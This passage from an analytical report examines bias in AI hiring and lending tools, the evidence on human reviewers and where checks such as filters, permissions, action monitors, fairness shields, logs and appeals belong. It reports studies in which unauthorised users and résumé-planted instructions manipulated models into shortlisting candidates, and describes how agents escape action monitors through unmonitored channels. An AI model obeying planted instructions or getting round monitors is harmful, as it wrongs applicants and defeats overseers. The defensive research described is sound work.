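Here v is the list of numbers representing the activity at some point in the model, u is the direction (with length 1), and b is the midpoint's position along u. The rest of the activity stays the same. They worked out the directions for race and gender from invented examples, then tried the repair on four open models with real résumés and realistic prompts. Bias fell to less than 1% in most cases and stayed below 2.5% in all. The repair also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7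 points. An employer that rents a closed model has no access to the model's internal activity, so only the provider could make this change.

Certifying a model once would require stronger evidence than any of this. A provider would have to fix its test in advance and publish the results for several models. Researchers would then need real selection rates from many employers that use those models with different prompts, interfaces, cut-offs and applicants. A high correlation between the test results and the selection rates would be encouraging but not sufficient. Even the correlation of 0.86 that Cyberey and colleagues found under ideal conditions leaves about a quarter of the variation in selection gaps unexplained, so some employers using a certified model could still have large gaps.

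A reliable upper limit on the gap that a certified model adds would be more convincing. If that gap never exceeded, say, two percentage points at any employer, including those whose prompts and interfaces the provider had never tried, each employer would have little need to repeat the test. Karvonen and Marks's repair comes closest to this, but they tried it on only about 110 real résumés, all from information technology, and a handful of prompts.

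Even that ceiling would apply only to bias that comes from the model, not to bias from an employer's own rules, such as an instruction to mark down candidates for career breaks.

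## Whether a human decision-maker catches the harm

A recruiter can protect applicants from a biased model by noticing its bad recommendations and overruling them. Many rules on AI decisions accept human involvement as a safeguard in some form, including Article 22 of the GDPR, California's privacy rules and the usage policies of OpenAI and Google. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that including a person is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't use that person to deflect blame for what the system does.

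A reviewer can fail by approving bad recommendations or by overturning good ones. Suppose a share e of the model's recommendations is wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share c of these but also overturns a share d of the right ones. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × d. In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 rejections were wrongful. A reviewer who catches 60% of those corrects 180, but if they also overturn 2% of the other 9,700, they add 194 mistakes, and the total rises from 300 to 314. An employer might accept this, since the added mistakes only lead to some unnecessary interviews, but a lender might not accept 194 bad loans. How often a reviewer disagrees with the model is therefore a poor measure of how good the review is.

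### Equal candidates and biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racially biased recommendations. They recruited Americans through an online panel and had usable data from 528. Each participant shortlisted candidates for four jobs, which were either well paid, such as nurse practitioner, or badly paid, such as housekeeper.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two of the résumés had white men's names, and two had the names of Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Memberships of student and ethnic associations also indicated the candidates' race or ethnicity. The researchers had chosen work histories that a separate group of people rated as similar in quality. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him. Every remaining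 shortlist therefore had either a white majority or a non-white one.

Participants did the first job without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral for one job, moderately biased for one and severely biased for one. The moderate bias either matched the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates or reversed them. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how likely participants were to choose a white majority.

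| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI (%) | Well-paid jobs: participants (%) | Badly paid jobs: AI (%) | Badly paid jobs: participants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Always favour white candidates | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| Moderately favour the others | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
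| Always favour the others | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

Without AI, participants showed no clear racial preference. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices didn't differ significantly from its recommendations. They resisted slightly when the AI was totally biased, but still followed its recommendations about 85% to 91% of the time.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers' discussion of the experiment, concludes that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate AI bias. The results support this for bias whose harm lies in a pattern of choices, as with the borderline payroll applicants. The four main candidates were about equally good, so a participant who used the recommendation to break a tie made a defensible choice every time, and four rounds gave participants little chance to see the pattern. The AI never recommended the unsuitable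 candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected an obviously bad recommendation.

Participants with a low opinion of the AI were only partly protected from its bias. For well-paid jobs, those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the AI always favoured non-white candidates. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by only 4 points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to notice.

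The experiment also tested a possible remedy, an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status. Employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants took the test before shortlisting candidates in half of the experiment's conditions and afterward in the other half. In some comparisons, those who took it first were about 13% more likely to make choices that ran against stereotypes, such as choosing Black candidates for well-paid jobs.

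University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that employers could add these tests to hiring training, but the evidence is thin. The order of the tasks changed the overall effect of job status, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their decisions either. If the test helped, it may have done so just by making people think about race before they started.

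### Professionals who ignored most of the advice

Experienced professionals might do better than an online panel. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

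The researchers first needed applicants whose true performance they knew. As a stand-in for work, members of the public added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict performance. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

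Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to choose without AI, 474 to see grades from the fair model and 477 to see grades from the generic one. They told participants which model the grades came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

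The warning made no measurable difference to how often people followed the advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. This result is easy to misread, because the advice had little influence in either case. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. EU Policy Lab's earlier note, *Fair decision making* (2024), reported that overseers largely ignored the advice.

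The advice still changed who was chosen, because small effects can add up over thousands of decisions. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and, according to the paper, became a preference for men with the generic model. The researchers' longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), is more cautious in its main results. It describes the generic model as reducing the bias against men, and finds the reversal among male participants.

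The results for nationality were different. The generic model increased the bias against Italian applicants, most of all among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias on their own. The fair model did not change German professionals' preference for German applicants. A model that ignores nationality doesn't remove any reason a reviewer already has for preferring Germans.

The professionals also missed most of the benefit of following the models. Those in banking got back about 110 points per loan with the generic model and 109 without AI, but would have got 120 if they had followed the model. Those in human resources chose applicants who completed about 60 sums, compared with 65 if they had followed the generic model and 61 if they had followed the fair one. These gaps are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test the models on.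 But the professionals' own choices were no better than random, so their many disagreements with the models did not reflect good judgment.

Participants rated the two models as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them about the difference. How much participants said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it. An employer that surveys its recruiters about their use of a screening tool may therefore learn very little about how much they actually rely on it.

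### Recruiters at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found a more encouraging result in real recruitment. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about vacancies. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates for each job. They can consult or skip the list, and can run their own searches either way. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025, for which recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates.

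Their measure, like an impact ratio, divides the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men they contacted. To estimate what the recommender would do alone, they took, for each job, as many names from the top of its list as the recruiter had contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
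| Recruiters who consulted the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| Their contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| Their contacts from later searches | 0.876 |

The recruiters improved on the recommender's list. For the jobs where they consulted it, the ratio was 0.710 at the top of the list and 0.791 among the candidates they picked from it, so their choices closed a little over a quarter of the gap to equality. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment closed almost none of the gap when the bias was moderate.

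The claim that recruiters and AI together do better than recruiters alone is weaker. Recruiters chose which jobs to consult the list for, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so the consulted and skipped jobs may differ. The recommender's ratios suggest that they do. Its ratio was 0.710 for consulted jobs and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for skipped jobs. Its lists were therefore about 0.03 more balanced for consulted jobs before recruiters did anything, and the advantage of recruiters with AI over recruiters alone was only 0.041 (0.854 against 0.813).

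Kaya and Bogers report that this advantage is statistically significant, but they give its size as 0.063, the difference between 0.876 and 0.813, so it is unclear which comparison they tested.

They suggest that seeing the list improves recruiters' later searches, but admit that they can't show how. The later searches could also look more balanced without any change in how recruiters search. If the list contains mostly men and recruiters contact some of them straight away, the people left to find in a later search will include relatively more women.

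The study can't show whether the right people got jobs, because Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired. But more balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, so there was no obvious loss of relevance.

### Why the results differ

Jobindex hid each candidate's name, photo, age and gender from recruiters, and in 2021 it stopped asking new job seekers for their gender. Kaya and Bogers worked out most of the missing genders from first names, which the recruiters didn't have. A recruiter who doesn't know which candidates are women can't easily prefer men, although a CV can contain other hints. In the other two experiments, the decision-makers could see race or gender.

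The advice also took different forms. Jobindex's recommender scores how well each CV matches the advertisement and lists the best hundred, from which a recruiter might contact about twenty. Recruiters therefore have to choose among its suggestions and can't simply agree with it. Wilson and colleagues' AI marked particular candidates as recommended, and participants had only five candidates to consider.

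The ability to search further may matter most. Recruiters who dislike the list at Jobindex can look for other people, and most did. The combined ratio of 0.854 is much closer to the figure for later searches than to the one for the list, which implies that roughly three quarters of the contacts came from the recruiters' own searches. The study is therefore mostly about people who search with some help from AI. Wilson and colleagues' experiment is closer to the job of a recruiter who has two hundred applications and a verdict on each.

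The difference between the two laboratory experiments probably has more to do with the candidates. Wilson and colleagues made the main candidates equally good, so little besides the recommendation distinguished them. Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed in age, education and income, and the professionals had stated their preferences on each before seeing any advice, so they had their own reasons to choose, even if those reasons turned out to be poor.

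### How recruiters see their own control

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. The recruiters generally believed they had the final say. Many said that AI made no decisions, or that they used it only for minor tasks.

Those tasks included listing the qualifications for a job, drafting interview questions and scoring guides, and summarising what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the information that recruiters later base their decisions on. A recruiter can reject every recommendation a model makes and still judge candidates by criteria the model wrote. None of the three quantitative studies would detect this, because they all measured choices between candidates after somebody had set the criteria.

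Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI, because their managers expected it, applicants were using it, and they needed to work faster. Yet they reported only marginal gains in efficiency, and some worried that staff, particularly junior staff, would lose skills. A recruiter who has never screened applications without a model may find it hard to tell when the model is wrong.

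The researchers wrote to 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, all of whom use these tools, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. They do suggest that a recruiter's sincere claim to be in control is weak evidence of control, which fits what Gaudeul and colleagues found about self-reports.

### What a reviewer needs

Whether reviewers catch the harm seems especially likely to depend on whether they form their own view before seeing the recommendation, can read the file, have enough time, and have the authority to overrule the recommendation. None of the three quantitative studies randomly varied any of these conditions, so the case for them rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

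Forming a view first should help because a recruiter who has already read "do not advance" may look for reasons to agree. Recording that view also lets the employer see how often the recommendation changes someone's mind. Wilson and colleagues' participants did one job without AI before the others, but they never judged the same candidates before and after seeing advice. At Jobindex, the model's output came before the recruiters' judgment, and the lists were still the most balanced. The main drawback is time, because an employer that has recruiters judge every application first saves none by using the model. It could do this for a random sample of applications instead.

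Everyone within each study had the same access to the file, so the studies can't measure what difference access makes. Wilson and colleagues' participants had the full résumés and still followed the AI, which shows that access isn't enough. But a reviewer needs the file to catch factual errors such as the miscounted years of payroll work.

There is some indirect evidence about the effect of time. Among Jobindex recruiters who consulted the list, the ratio was 0.734 for the candidates they saw, 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted, so the candidates who got the most attention were the most balanced group. Kaya and Bogers also think that heavy workloads explain some of the variation from month to month, but they didn't test this. Wilson and colleagues gave all participants four minutes, to match the pace of real screening, so we don't know whether they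 would have done better with more time.

All the participants in these studies had the authority to overrule the AI. In a real organisation, people may have formal authority but not use it. The thirteen Joint Research Centre participants who gave follow-up interviews generally saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities was in a similar position when DOGE refused his request to spare some grants.

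In a more direct test of warning reviewers about bias, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the generic model just as often despite the warning. But in a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, cited by Wilson and colleagues, people relied less on recommendations when they noticed the bias themselves. A general warning may be too abstract, and showing a recruiter how many men and women the tool recommended last month might work better.

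The professionals in the follow-up interviews also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Feedback would presumably help, but the evidence from Jobindex is ambiguous. Recruiters there see candidates' replies, and those who consulted the recommender produced increasingly balanced lists over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters were learning the tool's weaknesses. But the recommender's own lists for those jobs also improved over the same period, although Jobindex never retrained it, so the change may have come from the CVs in the database.

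### Reviewing from a summary

In all three studies, reviewers could see the main facts about each candidate, which the loan officer with a half-page summary can't do. *Crediting humans*, a study of consumer lending, points out how little evidence there is about how people work with these systems in practice, but part of the problem can be deduced without that evidence.

Two loan files may be identical except that one contains a permanent contract starting in June. If the model leaves the contract out, the officer receives the same summary for both and has no basis for treating them differently. The limit on text filters, min(p, 1 − p), then also applies to the officer. If 20% of the applicants with this summary have such a contract and should get the loan, and the rest should not, even an experienced and well-meaning officer can't get the error rate below 20% without more information.

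A careful officer who knows that summaries leave things out may open the file whenever something seems odd. That works when the summary has a visible gap, such as no mention of income, but not when it reads as complete, like the summary in Rickman's care records that described Mrs Smith as independent.

Some lenders might link each sentence of the summary to the page that supports it. The links would help the officer catch the false report of a missed payment, but not the omission of the contract, because the summary has no sentence about it. A form with fixed headings would help more. If the model has to fill in "changes in income expected this year" and writes "none found", the omission becomes a false statement that the officer can check against the file.

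The lender could also have officers read the whole file for a random one in twenty applications. This would show how often the summaries leave out something that matters, but it would directly help only about one in twenty of the people affected. The applicant already knows about the contract and would probably notice its absence if the lender showed them the summary before deciding.

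## Where in the pipeline each check belongs

The applicant is better placed than the officer to notice that the contract is missing from the loan summary. More generally, a check works only where somebody has the information to recognise a fault and the power to act on it. Both change as an output passes from the provider to the deployer and then affects the applicant.

| Stage | Who runs the check | What they can see | What they can stop | Main costs |
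|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and testing | Provider | The model's internals and its behaviour on test cases | Tendencies that affect every customer | Time, money and sometimes a little of the model's ability |
| Provider's filters | Provider | One prompt or conversation and the reply | Text that is harmful in itself | Wrongful blocking and a short delay |
| Monitoring of whole accounts | Provider | Many prompts and replies from one customer | Forbidden uses and repeated faults | Privacy; a mistaken suspension halts all the customer's work |
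| Application's set-up and permissions | Deployer or its software supplier | The files, the deployer's rules and who is asking | Banned criteria, unauthorised changes and errors that the file reveals | Work to set up; strict rules may block legitimate exceptions |
| Point of decision | Deployer | The action about to happen, and the file if a reviewer opens it | A wrong decision before it takes effect | Delay and reviewers' time |
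| Log of decisions | Deployer or auditor | Decisions across many cases | The continuation of a pattern | Storage of sensitive data; help comes too late for some people |
| Appeal | Deployer, regulator or court, once the applicant complains | Facts that never reached the file | The lasting effects of one wrong decision | Long delays and a burden on the applicant |

Much of the dispute over moderation, audits and regulation is therefore about different rows of this table. Context-aware moderation improves the filters and can also run inside the application. Decision audits need the log. Rules that apply to a particular use can require a check at any stage, including several where the provider or the deployer would otherwise have little reason to run one.

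### What the provider can check

Training is the only stage where one fix helps every customer's applicants. If Google trains Gemma to stop leaving out women's health conditions, every council that installs the new version benefits. But the provider has to work with invented or borrowed cases, and it doesn't know the lender's cut-off or who will apply.

The provider's filters handle real requests, usually one conversation at a time. *Magnet* (2026) argues that this lack of memory across conversations is the main weakness in detecting misuse, because a user can build up a harmful capability through separate requests that each look harmless. An employer's 10,000 polite rejections can also look harmless one by one but be harmful together, although the employer isn't trying to hide anything.

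Monitoring whole accounts gives the provider some record of past use, but the provider still can't observe the harm. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with psychological harm from chatbots. Such harm may develop over many conversations and depends heavily on the person, so they detected eight behaviours in a model's replies that make it more likely, and added up the detections over time. They built and tested their detectors on 47,062 synthetic replies, and people checked a selection of the labels. On a separate dataset called DelusionEval, the risky behaviours clustered within conversations, which suggests that adding them up provides information that single replies don't.

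A provider could adapt this method to hiring and lending. It can't see an unfair refusal, but it could count how many of an employer's rejections name no unmet requirement, or how many of a lender's summaries mention marital status. A high count would justify contacting the customer, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had lost a job or a loan unfairly. Contacting the customer is a better first step than closing the account, which would hold up every application the customer is handling.

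### Rules and permissions in the application

The application is the software that the deployer puts around the model. It is the earliest stage with access to the applicant's file, the deployer's rules and the identity of the person making a request. Identity matters because some requests are proper only from certain people. For example, an employer might let an administrator waive a required qualification but allow an ordinary recruiter only to ask for an assessment.

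In a second study, Roy and colleagues tested whether models respect such limits. They used 56 résumés, four for each of the 14 jobs, and the same four models as in their study of decision interfaces. Half the résumés lacked three required qualifications. An unauthorised user then asked the model to drop a requirement and shortlist the candidate.

When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied about 65% of the time. That fell to 6% when the prompt either said that no user could change the rules or listed which users could. Marking the user's text to distinguish it from the employer's instructions lowered the figure to about 1%. With permissions and marking together, the models still complied with authorised requests far more often than unauthorised ones, and three of the four complied with every authorised request. Testing both kinds of request was important because a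 model that refused every exception would look perfectly secure but be useless to the administrator.

Applicants can also try to influence the result by putting instructions to the model in their résumés. Roy and colleagues report that separating résumé text from the employer's instructions cut compliance with these planted instructions from about 96% to under 6%, but the effect varied by model. A warning that the résumé was only evidence was enough for GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax and DeepSeek complied much less often when the résumé text was also marked throughout, but Nemotron still followed the planted instructions. An employer therefore has to test the protection on the model it uses.

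The models' explanations also changed when a manipulation succeeded. Roy and colleagues compared 2,191 pairs of assessments in which the model originally decided against what the manipulator wanted. The decision flipped in 93 pairs, and in all 93 the justification had a new fault, such as recording a missing qualification as present. Only 8 of the 2,098 pairs with an unchanged decision had a new fault. A check that compares the decision, the stated reasons and the résumé might therefore catch many manipulations that got past the earlier protections.

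All these protections are instructions that a model may not follow. Roy and colleagues conclude that the application itself must verify who the user is and enforce permissions for consequential actions. They tested a fixed set of manipulations, so a determined person who kept adapting might succeed more often. Permissions also protect the deployer's rules whether or not those rules are fair.

### When a check on actions can be exact

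Some agents carry out decisions as well as recommend them. An agent might read an application, reject it and email the applicant, or set the interest rate on a loan. An action monitor checks each action just before it happens and can stop it. After covering guards that read text in Theorem 1, Amer and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 when an action monitor can enforce a rule without mistakes.

They treat a program's behaviour as a sequence of actions. A rule defines a set of forbidden sequences, Bad. If a sequence is in Bad, so is every longer sequence that starts with it, because a program can't undo a violation by carrying on. Write s for the actions so far and a for the next one. As long as s is permitted, an exact monitor follows this rule:

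stop before a if and only if the sequence sa is in Bad

Theorem 2 states that an exact monitor exists if and only if Bad is decidable, the same condition as in Theorem 1. The proof is also much the same, except that the monitor runs the deciding algorithm before each action instead of once on a finished text.

Rules about actions satisfy this condition more easily than rules about the meaning or effect of a text. Suppose the rule forbids an agent from deleting applications. A guard would have to predict from a program's text whether it would ever delete one, which no algorithm can do for every program. The monitor can instead stop the program when it is about to delete an application.

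The employer could also require a recruiter's approval before any rejection goes out. Bad would then contain every sequence in which the agent rejects an applicant without prior approval for that applicant. A simple program can detect these sequences, so the monitor can be exact. A guard that reads the agent's messages would have to guess whether a phrase like "I'll let the candidate know" meant that an email was about to go out.

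Amer and colleagues require that someone specify the forbidden actions precisely, and that the monitor see every action and be able to stop it. An agent that can also send email through an unmonitored account escapes the check.

The monitor also guarantees only that its own rule is followed. It can ensure that a recruiter approved a rejection, but not that the recruiter was right, because "Reject applicant 212" is the same action whether or not applicant 212 is qualified. A rule against unfair rejections is therefore no easier to enforce with the monitor than with a text filter.

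A monitor also doesn't help when the harmful act is delivering a text. Amer and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that checking whether a program has delivered a forbidden text is at least as hard as checking the text. The lender's model finishes its work when it delivers the summary, so a monitor on the model would face the same problem as a guard. A monitor on the officer's software could do more, such as preventing the officer from recording a refusal before opening the file.

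### Checks on agents in current use

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, announced one such check in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The check sits between an agent and its tools, the other software the agent can call, and compares each request with rules the deployer has written. Staff can write the rules in ordinary English, and the service converts them into Cedar, a formal language.

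AWS keeps the check outside both the model and the application so that the model can't get around it and auditors can examine it independently. The check blocks any action that no rule allows, but it covers only the requests that go through it. AWS also logs each decision to allow or block a request.

The basic rules depend only on the current request. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that also depend on what the agent did earlier. One example permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved selling that number of those shares within the past hour. A lender could write a similar rule for refusals, or cap the total that an agent may lend. The lender could first run the rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, to find out how much delay the rule would cause.

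These rules can use at most the last 24 hours of history, and only from the current session. A session is a group of requests that the deployer's software labels as belonging together. Each new session starts with an empty history, so a limit of fifty rejections per session doesn't limit the total number of rejections.

Anthropic uses a classifier for a similar purpose in Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The classifier checks whether each action is destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems, so it can handle actions that nobody listed in advance, but it makes mistakes.

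Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human approval. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

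The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier works. Still, ordinary users also approve 97% of these requests, whereas they reject 39% of whole plans. An employer might therefore get better scrutiny by asking recruiters to approve a shortlist, with the reasons for it, than by asking them to approve two hundred rejections one by one.

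The classifier's success is harder to transfer to hiring. An unfair rejection looks like any other rejection, so it is harder to spot than a command to delete a database. When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In hiring, the same fallback would send the most doubtful cases to a reviewer who may have stopped paying attention.

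### Patterns across cases

A monitor that checks each action separately would allow every rejection in the payroll example if a recruiter had approved each one, even if borderline women were rejected more often than borderline men. To detect that disparity, the monitor needs a running count of outcomes for each group.

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor that keeps such a count and changes some decisions. For each person, the shield receives the person's group, the recommended decision and a penalty for reversing it, which can be lower for a borderline case than for a clear one. The shield must keep the gap between the groups' acceptance rates below a set limit at the end of a fixed number of decisions, with the total penalty as low as possible.

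It plans by working backwards from the end. If the final gap is within the limit, no further cost remains, and if it isn't, the shield treats the cost as infinite. Before that, the lowest expected cost after a history τ is:

v(τ) = Σ over x of θ(x) × min{ v(τ, x, keep), c + v(τ, x, reverse) }

Here x is a possible next case, θ(x) is its probability, and c is the cost of reversing the recommendation in that case. The shield doesn't have to store the full history. For acceptance rates, it needs only the number of applicants and the number accepted in each group.

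Training a model to be fair doesn't remove the need for this kind of check, because even a fair process produces some batches with unequal acceptance rates. Suppose it accepts, on average, 30% of applicants from each of two groups, and a batch contains 20 people from each. In roughly two batches out of five, the acceptance rates will differ by at least 15 percentage points by chance.

The shields in that study do nothing until the gap nears the limit, then act abruptly. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) describe an energy shield that reverses decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the gap widens. They tested it on three public datasets about income, credit and reoffending. After 500 people, the energy shield had reversed about 25 decisions on average and left a gap of 2.6 percentage points. One of the earlier shields had reversed about 6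 but left a gap of 7.2 points. Both gaps were well within the 15-point limit.

The shield's target may also be impossible to meet after only a few decisions. After four applicants, the only possible acceptance rates are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, so none falls between 60% and 70%. Cano and colleagues therefore let the deployer set a starting period during which the target doesn't apply, which leaves people who apply in that period without its protection.

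Equal rates over time can also hide unfairness to particular people. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example where, in the first 1,000 decisions, group A's acceptance rate is 50% and group B's is 35%. One kind of shield would then allow a rate of 72% for group B in the next 1,000, because the two periods together stay within the limit. The higher rate doesn't help the members of group B who were rejected in the first period.

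Employers and lenders would have trouble using these shields as designed. They often don't know each applicant's group, and an American employer that reversed a decision because of someone's race or sex would probably be breaking the law. It would be safer to use the shields as alarms. When the gap passes a limit, the software could pause the agent and have somebody examine the recent files. The pause would delay the next applicants, including people whose applications had nothing to do with the gap.

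### Logs of decisions

A log serves the same purpose more slowly. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models. One mechanism they describe is a log that records the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings and some measure of uncertainty for each output. They found no standard format for these logs.

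For the payroll or loan case, the log also has to record what people did. Roy and colleagues recommend storing the evidence, the model's assessment, any authorised exception and the final decision separately. For example, a candidate may reach the shortlist because the model found the required qualification or because an administrator waived it. If the log contains only "shortlisted", an auditor can't tell whether the model made a mistake or somebody made an exception.

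An employer can find patterns in its logs only after enough people have applied. In the earlier example, with selection rates of 30% and 21%, the gap became significant at about 420 applicants. An employer with 100 applicants a month would need just over four months to reach that number. By then, about 140 people from the second group would have applied, and roughly 13 fewer of them would have been selected than at the first group's rate. The employer can still invite some of the rejected applicants back if the log records who they are and the jobs are still open.

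### Appeals

An appeal can correct mistakes that no earlier check could have found. For instance, a lender will learn that a missed payment was the bank's error only if the applicant or the bank says so. American credit law requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, so the applicant knows what to dispute.

Appeals work better in lending than in hiring, because a lender can reverse a refusal weeks later, while an employer may already have given the job to someone else. In both cases, appeals put the burden of correcting the error on the person harmed. If a lender wrongly refuses 300 people and one in ten appeals, 270 are still without a loan even if every appeal succeeds.

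When an appeal reveals an error, a lender can use its log to find other applicants who may have been affected. If one applicant shows that the summary left out a contract starting in June, the lender can search the log for other refused applicants with future start dates in their files and check whether their summaries omitted those dates too. One appeal could then lead to corrections for people who never knew why they were refused.

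Research has paid relatively little attention to this stage. Chaturvedi and colleagues divide accountability into five parts, ranging from explaining decisions to enforcing rules and correcting mistakes. The last part gets the least attention in the studies they reviewed. They also found that technical controls close to the model, such as logging, are well developed, while methods of human oversight and governance have mostly been tested only in simulations. Yet the legal duties are most detailed for oversight and monitoring after release.

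### The loan summary at each stage

The lender's summary contains several faults, each first detectable at a different point. The table's middle column covers signs that a model tends to make such a mistake. The last column covers the mistake in this applicant's case, or across many of the lender's real files if one case can't reveal it.

| Fault | First warning, before anyone applies | First chance to catch it in real use |
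|---|---|---|
| The summary reports two missed payments, but the file contains one | Provider's tests on files with known contents | A check in the application that compares the summary with the file |
| The one missed payment was the bank's error | None | The applicant, if the lender shows them the summary before deciding; otherwise an appeal |
| The summary omits the permanent contract | Provider's or lender's tests for omissions | The application, if the summary must list expected changes in income; otherwise an officer who opens the file |
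| The summary mentions the divorce, and the officer refuses the loan because of it | Lender's tests of its own set-up | A rule in the application that removes marital status |
| Summaries open with the risks when the applicant has a foreign name | Name-swap tests by the provider or the lender | Account monitoring by the provider, if it keeps the records; otherwise the lender's log |

During training and testing, the provider can measure how often its model invents a missed payment or leaves out a future contract. It can't judge whether a summary should mention a divorce without knowing who will read it. Once the summary is written, an ordinary content filter would pass it.

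Account monitoring could detect the effect of foreign names before the lender decides on any loans, because the pattern is already in the summaries. The provider would have to keep thousands of summaries and guess applicants' backgrounds from their names to find it. A lender that stores its own summaries could run the same comparison without sending anyone's data elsewhere.

The application is the best place to deal with the first false statement, the omission and the divorce, because it has the file and the lender's rules and can act before the officer forms a view. If it misses the divorce, the next opportunity comes when the officer records a reason for the refusal. But an officer who knows that marital status is an unlawful reason is unlikely to write it down, so the only evidence may come from later comparing refusals among married and divorced applicants.

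When the loan decision is made, only an officer who opens the file can find the contract or correct the number of missed payments. The log can show whether people with foreign names get fewer loans as well as harsher summaries. No test of the model could have predicted the bank's error, and it may go unnoticed until the applicant sees what the lender relied on.

### Who can act on what they find

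The provider can retrain the model but rarely learns who got the loan or whether they repaid it, while the lender has those records but can't retrain a model it rents. If the lender finds that foreign names affect the model's output, it can hide names from the model, rewrite the prompt or switch to another provider, but the fault remains for the provider's other customers.

Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that accountability most often breaks down at this boundary, because a deployer has no authority over the provider. The deployer can choose a different model, negotiate a contract or rely on whatever duties the law places on the provider. An update can invalidate all the lender's tests, but whether the lender is even told about it may depend on the contract.

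Chaturvedi and colleagues propose dividing responsibility by stage. The provider would answer for the record of the model and its training. The application's developer and the deployer would answer for the prompts, filters and logs. The deployer and its professional staff would answer for the review, and the deployer for audits and redress. Within the organisation, a named person would be responsible for each override and each change to the settings. The proposal is a synthesis of the literature and hasn't been tested in practice.

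Their scheme also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. For agents, they suggest requiring advance authorisation, limiting how much an agent may do, and making its actions reversible. An employer can withdraw a rejection email within an hour without much harm, but it can't easily withdraw a job offer it has made to somebody else.

Naming a responsible person doesn't help when that person wants the harmful result. DOGE controlled the question, the labels and the cancellation lists, so it would have run every check available to a deployer. The check that worked came from a court, thirteen months after the terminations. When a deployer wants the harmful result, somebody else, such as the provider, a regulator or the people affected, has to control at least one check.

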